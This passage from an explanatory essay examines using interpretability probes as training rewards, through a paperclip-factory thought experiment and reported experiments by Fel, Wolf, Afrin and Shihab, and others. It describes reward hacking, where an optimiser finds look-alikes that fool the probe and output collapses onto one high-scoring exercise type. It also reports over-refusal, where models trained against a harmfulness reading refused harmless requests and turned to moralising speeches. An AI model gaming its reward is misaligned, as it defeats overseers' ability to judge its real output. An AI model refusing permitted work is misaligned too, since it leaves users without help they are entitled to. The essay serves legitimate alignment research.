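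The number puzzles had an honest solution that was easy to learn. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that training generally favors the easiest way to earn the reward. If there is an acceptable way to earn it, the reading only has to make cheating harder than that. If the only way to do well is to defeat the reading, it has to withstand every method of defeating it that training can find. The owners would be in the first, easier position if real paperclips cost little more than look-alikes.

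In a separate experiment on images, Fel and colleagues changed what a network relies on instead of what its output contains. They trained it to distinguish land birds from water birds using 2,066 pictures in which every land bird was on land and every water bird on water, so the labels did not show whether the bird or the background mattered. After ordinary training, the network was right only 51.6% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background. Penalising it whenever its answer depended on its internal representation of the background raised that to between 93% and 97.7%.

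This comes close to controlling what an objective is anchored to, in a case where training examples could not do so. But Fel and colleagues had to know that the background was the rival explanation, and they needed pictures of the same 64 birds on both backgrounds to find the direction for it. The choice of direction also mattered. With the main network frozen, penalising the average difference between the two backgrounds gave about 90% accuracy on the worst combination, while penalising the direction from a trained probe gave about 80%. A probe may detect a concept through anything that correlates with it, so the best direction for detection is not always the best one to train on.

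### Why an accurate probe is not enough

A probe can classify nearly every outcome correctly and still be a bad target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the factory's AI can bring about 10,000 outcomes. Of these, 100 are paperclips, which average about 3 on the owners' probe, and 10 are look-alikes, which average about 5. The other 9,890 average about −2. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and any score above 1 counts as a paperclip.

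On average, the probe misses about two paperclips and wrongly accepts 13 ordinary outcomes and all ten look-alikes. That makes about 26 mistakes in 10,000 outcomes, so it is right 99.7% of the time. A test on 500 random outcomes would have a 60% chance of including no look-alikes.

Now suppose the AI examines a number of outcomes at random and brings about the one with the highest score. The chances of each result are:

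| Outcomes examined | Paperclip | Look-alike | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 58% | 9% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 49% | almost 0 |
| 10,000 | 8% | 92% | almost 0 |

At first, searching harder helps the AI find paperclips instead of junk. After that, it mostly helps the AI find look-alikes. The probe and its accuracy on random outcomes are the same in every row. As with adversarial images, the search causes the problem, though here nobody is trying to fool the probe.

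The look-alikes could score higher than real paperclips if the probe learned from photographs, because an object with an exaggerated outline and a bright metallic finish might resemble the typical paperclip more strongly than any real one does. As in the dispute over smiling faces, the AI as a whole might be able to distinguish the look-alike from a paperclip, but only the probe affects the reward.

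An inaccurate probe can also be useful if the search is mild enough. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programming exercises of suitable difficulty, meaning that a second model would solve them one to three times in eight attempts. Their probe for suitability averaged only 65% accuracy across suitable and unsuitable exercises, where guessing would give 50%. Using it as a reward still raised the share of suitable exercises from 10% to 20%. But the model also began repeating one kind of exercise that the probe scored highly. Exercises about putting things in order rose from 32% to 74% of the total.

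### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to optimise less. In the paperclip example, an AI that picks at random from everything scoring above 1 gets a paperclip 81% of the time. If it picks from scores between 2 and 4, where most paperclips are, it gets one 97% of the time. With real models, developers more often add a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. Wolf and colleagues found that a weak penalty gave more suitable exercises but less variety, and that a strong one did the reverse. To choose how much to optimise, the owners would have to know how common look-alikes are and how highly they score, which they can't learn from the probe. They would also have to accept fewer paperclips than stronger optimisation might produce.

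Reading from a frozen copy stops the model from changing the activity that determines its reward, but the model can still learn to produce outputs that the copy misjudges. Fel and colleagues saw this when they trained two language models not to help with harmful requests, using a frozen reading of harmfulness as the entire reward. On a standard test, harmfulness fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the models also refused 14–20% of harmless requests, up from 2% before training. With much longer training, their answers turned into moralising speeches or repeated refusals. The reading was accurate enough to score these answers low for harmfulness, but they were unhelpful because harmfulness was only part of what the designers cared about.

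The owners could also update the probe when they find look-alikes. In a small experiment, Wolf and colleagues collected unsuitable exercises that the probe had scored highly and used them to train an extra probe that limited the reward. This kept most of the improvement and prevented the collapse onto one subject. They could recognise the probe's mistakes by having the second model attempt the exercises. The factory's owners would need some independent way to recognise a bad paperclip, such as clipping paper with it. If they had a test that worked for every object the AI might make, they could use it as the reward and wouldn't need the probe.

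Nanda worries more about probes that developers retrain regularly than about frozen ones. After a model is trained against a fixed probe, that probe may no longer read it as before, but researchers can probably fit another. If they keep refitting and training, they may eventually get a model that no simple probe can read. A reader replied that Nanda hadn't shown why a concept that had merely moved to a new direction in the model would later become harder to find. Other critics want to keep internal readings out of training altogether so that some remain available as an independent check. Nanda answers that interpretability includes many tools and that training against one may leave others working, but thinks only research can show how far this is true.

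Combining several readings helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose $J$ probes have errors of the same size, with standard deviation $\sigma$ and average correlation $\rho$ between them. The variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Five probes with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the total above two. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this formula for language models that judge other models' answers. They prove that scores alone can't reveal an error all the judges share, because if every judge overrates an answer, the scores look the same as if the answer were good. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that when judges share a bias, training on the average of more and more of them leads to the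 behaviour that the biased average favours.

In the paperclip example, averaging would make things worse if all the probes scored look-alikes at about 5. With five probes whose other errors were independent, the random variation would shrink by more than half. A real paperclip would then rarely get the highest score by chance, so the AI would choose a look-alike almost every time. Taking the lowest score would help if at least one probe rated look-alikes low. Wolf and colleagues tried this with two probes. The share of exercises on the most common subject fell from 74% to 69% for one solver and from 67% to 54% for another, but some suitable exercises were lost in both cases.

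More encouragingly, Afrin and Shihab also prove that if large errors are sufficiently rare, the most a search can gain from the judges' mistakes grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers it examines. Going from a thousand answers to a million raises this limit by about 41%. For a search that adapts to earlier scores, the guarantee holds only if large errors remain just as rare as it adapts. An AI that learns from each score how to design a more convincing paperclip could easily break that condition.

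None of these remedies deals with a later ontological shift. A frozen copy keeps the concept the model had when it was copied. Suppose the AI later invents a material that holds sheets of paper together by forces the copy has never encountered. The copy will still score a paperclip-shaped piece of it, but no earlier test showed that its scores for such objects are meaningful. By then the AI may understand much better than the copy what the owners wanted a paperclip for, but the AI's reward will still depend on the older concept.

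Reading from the current model would let the concept improve, but the owners would have to find it again after the shift. The old "paperclip" state may have split into several, one for things that look like paperclips and others for different ways of holding paper. This is the utility rebinding problem again. A new probe doesn't solve it, because the owners need labelled examples to train one, and to label them they must first decide which of the new objects count as paperclips.
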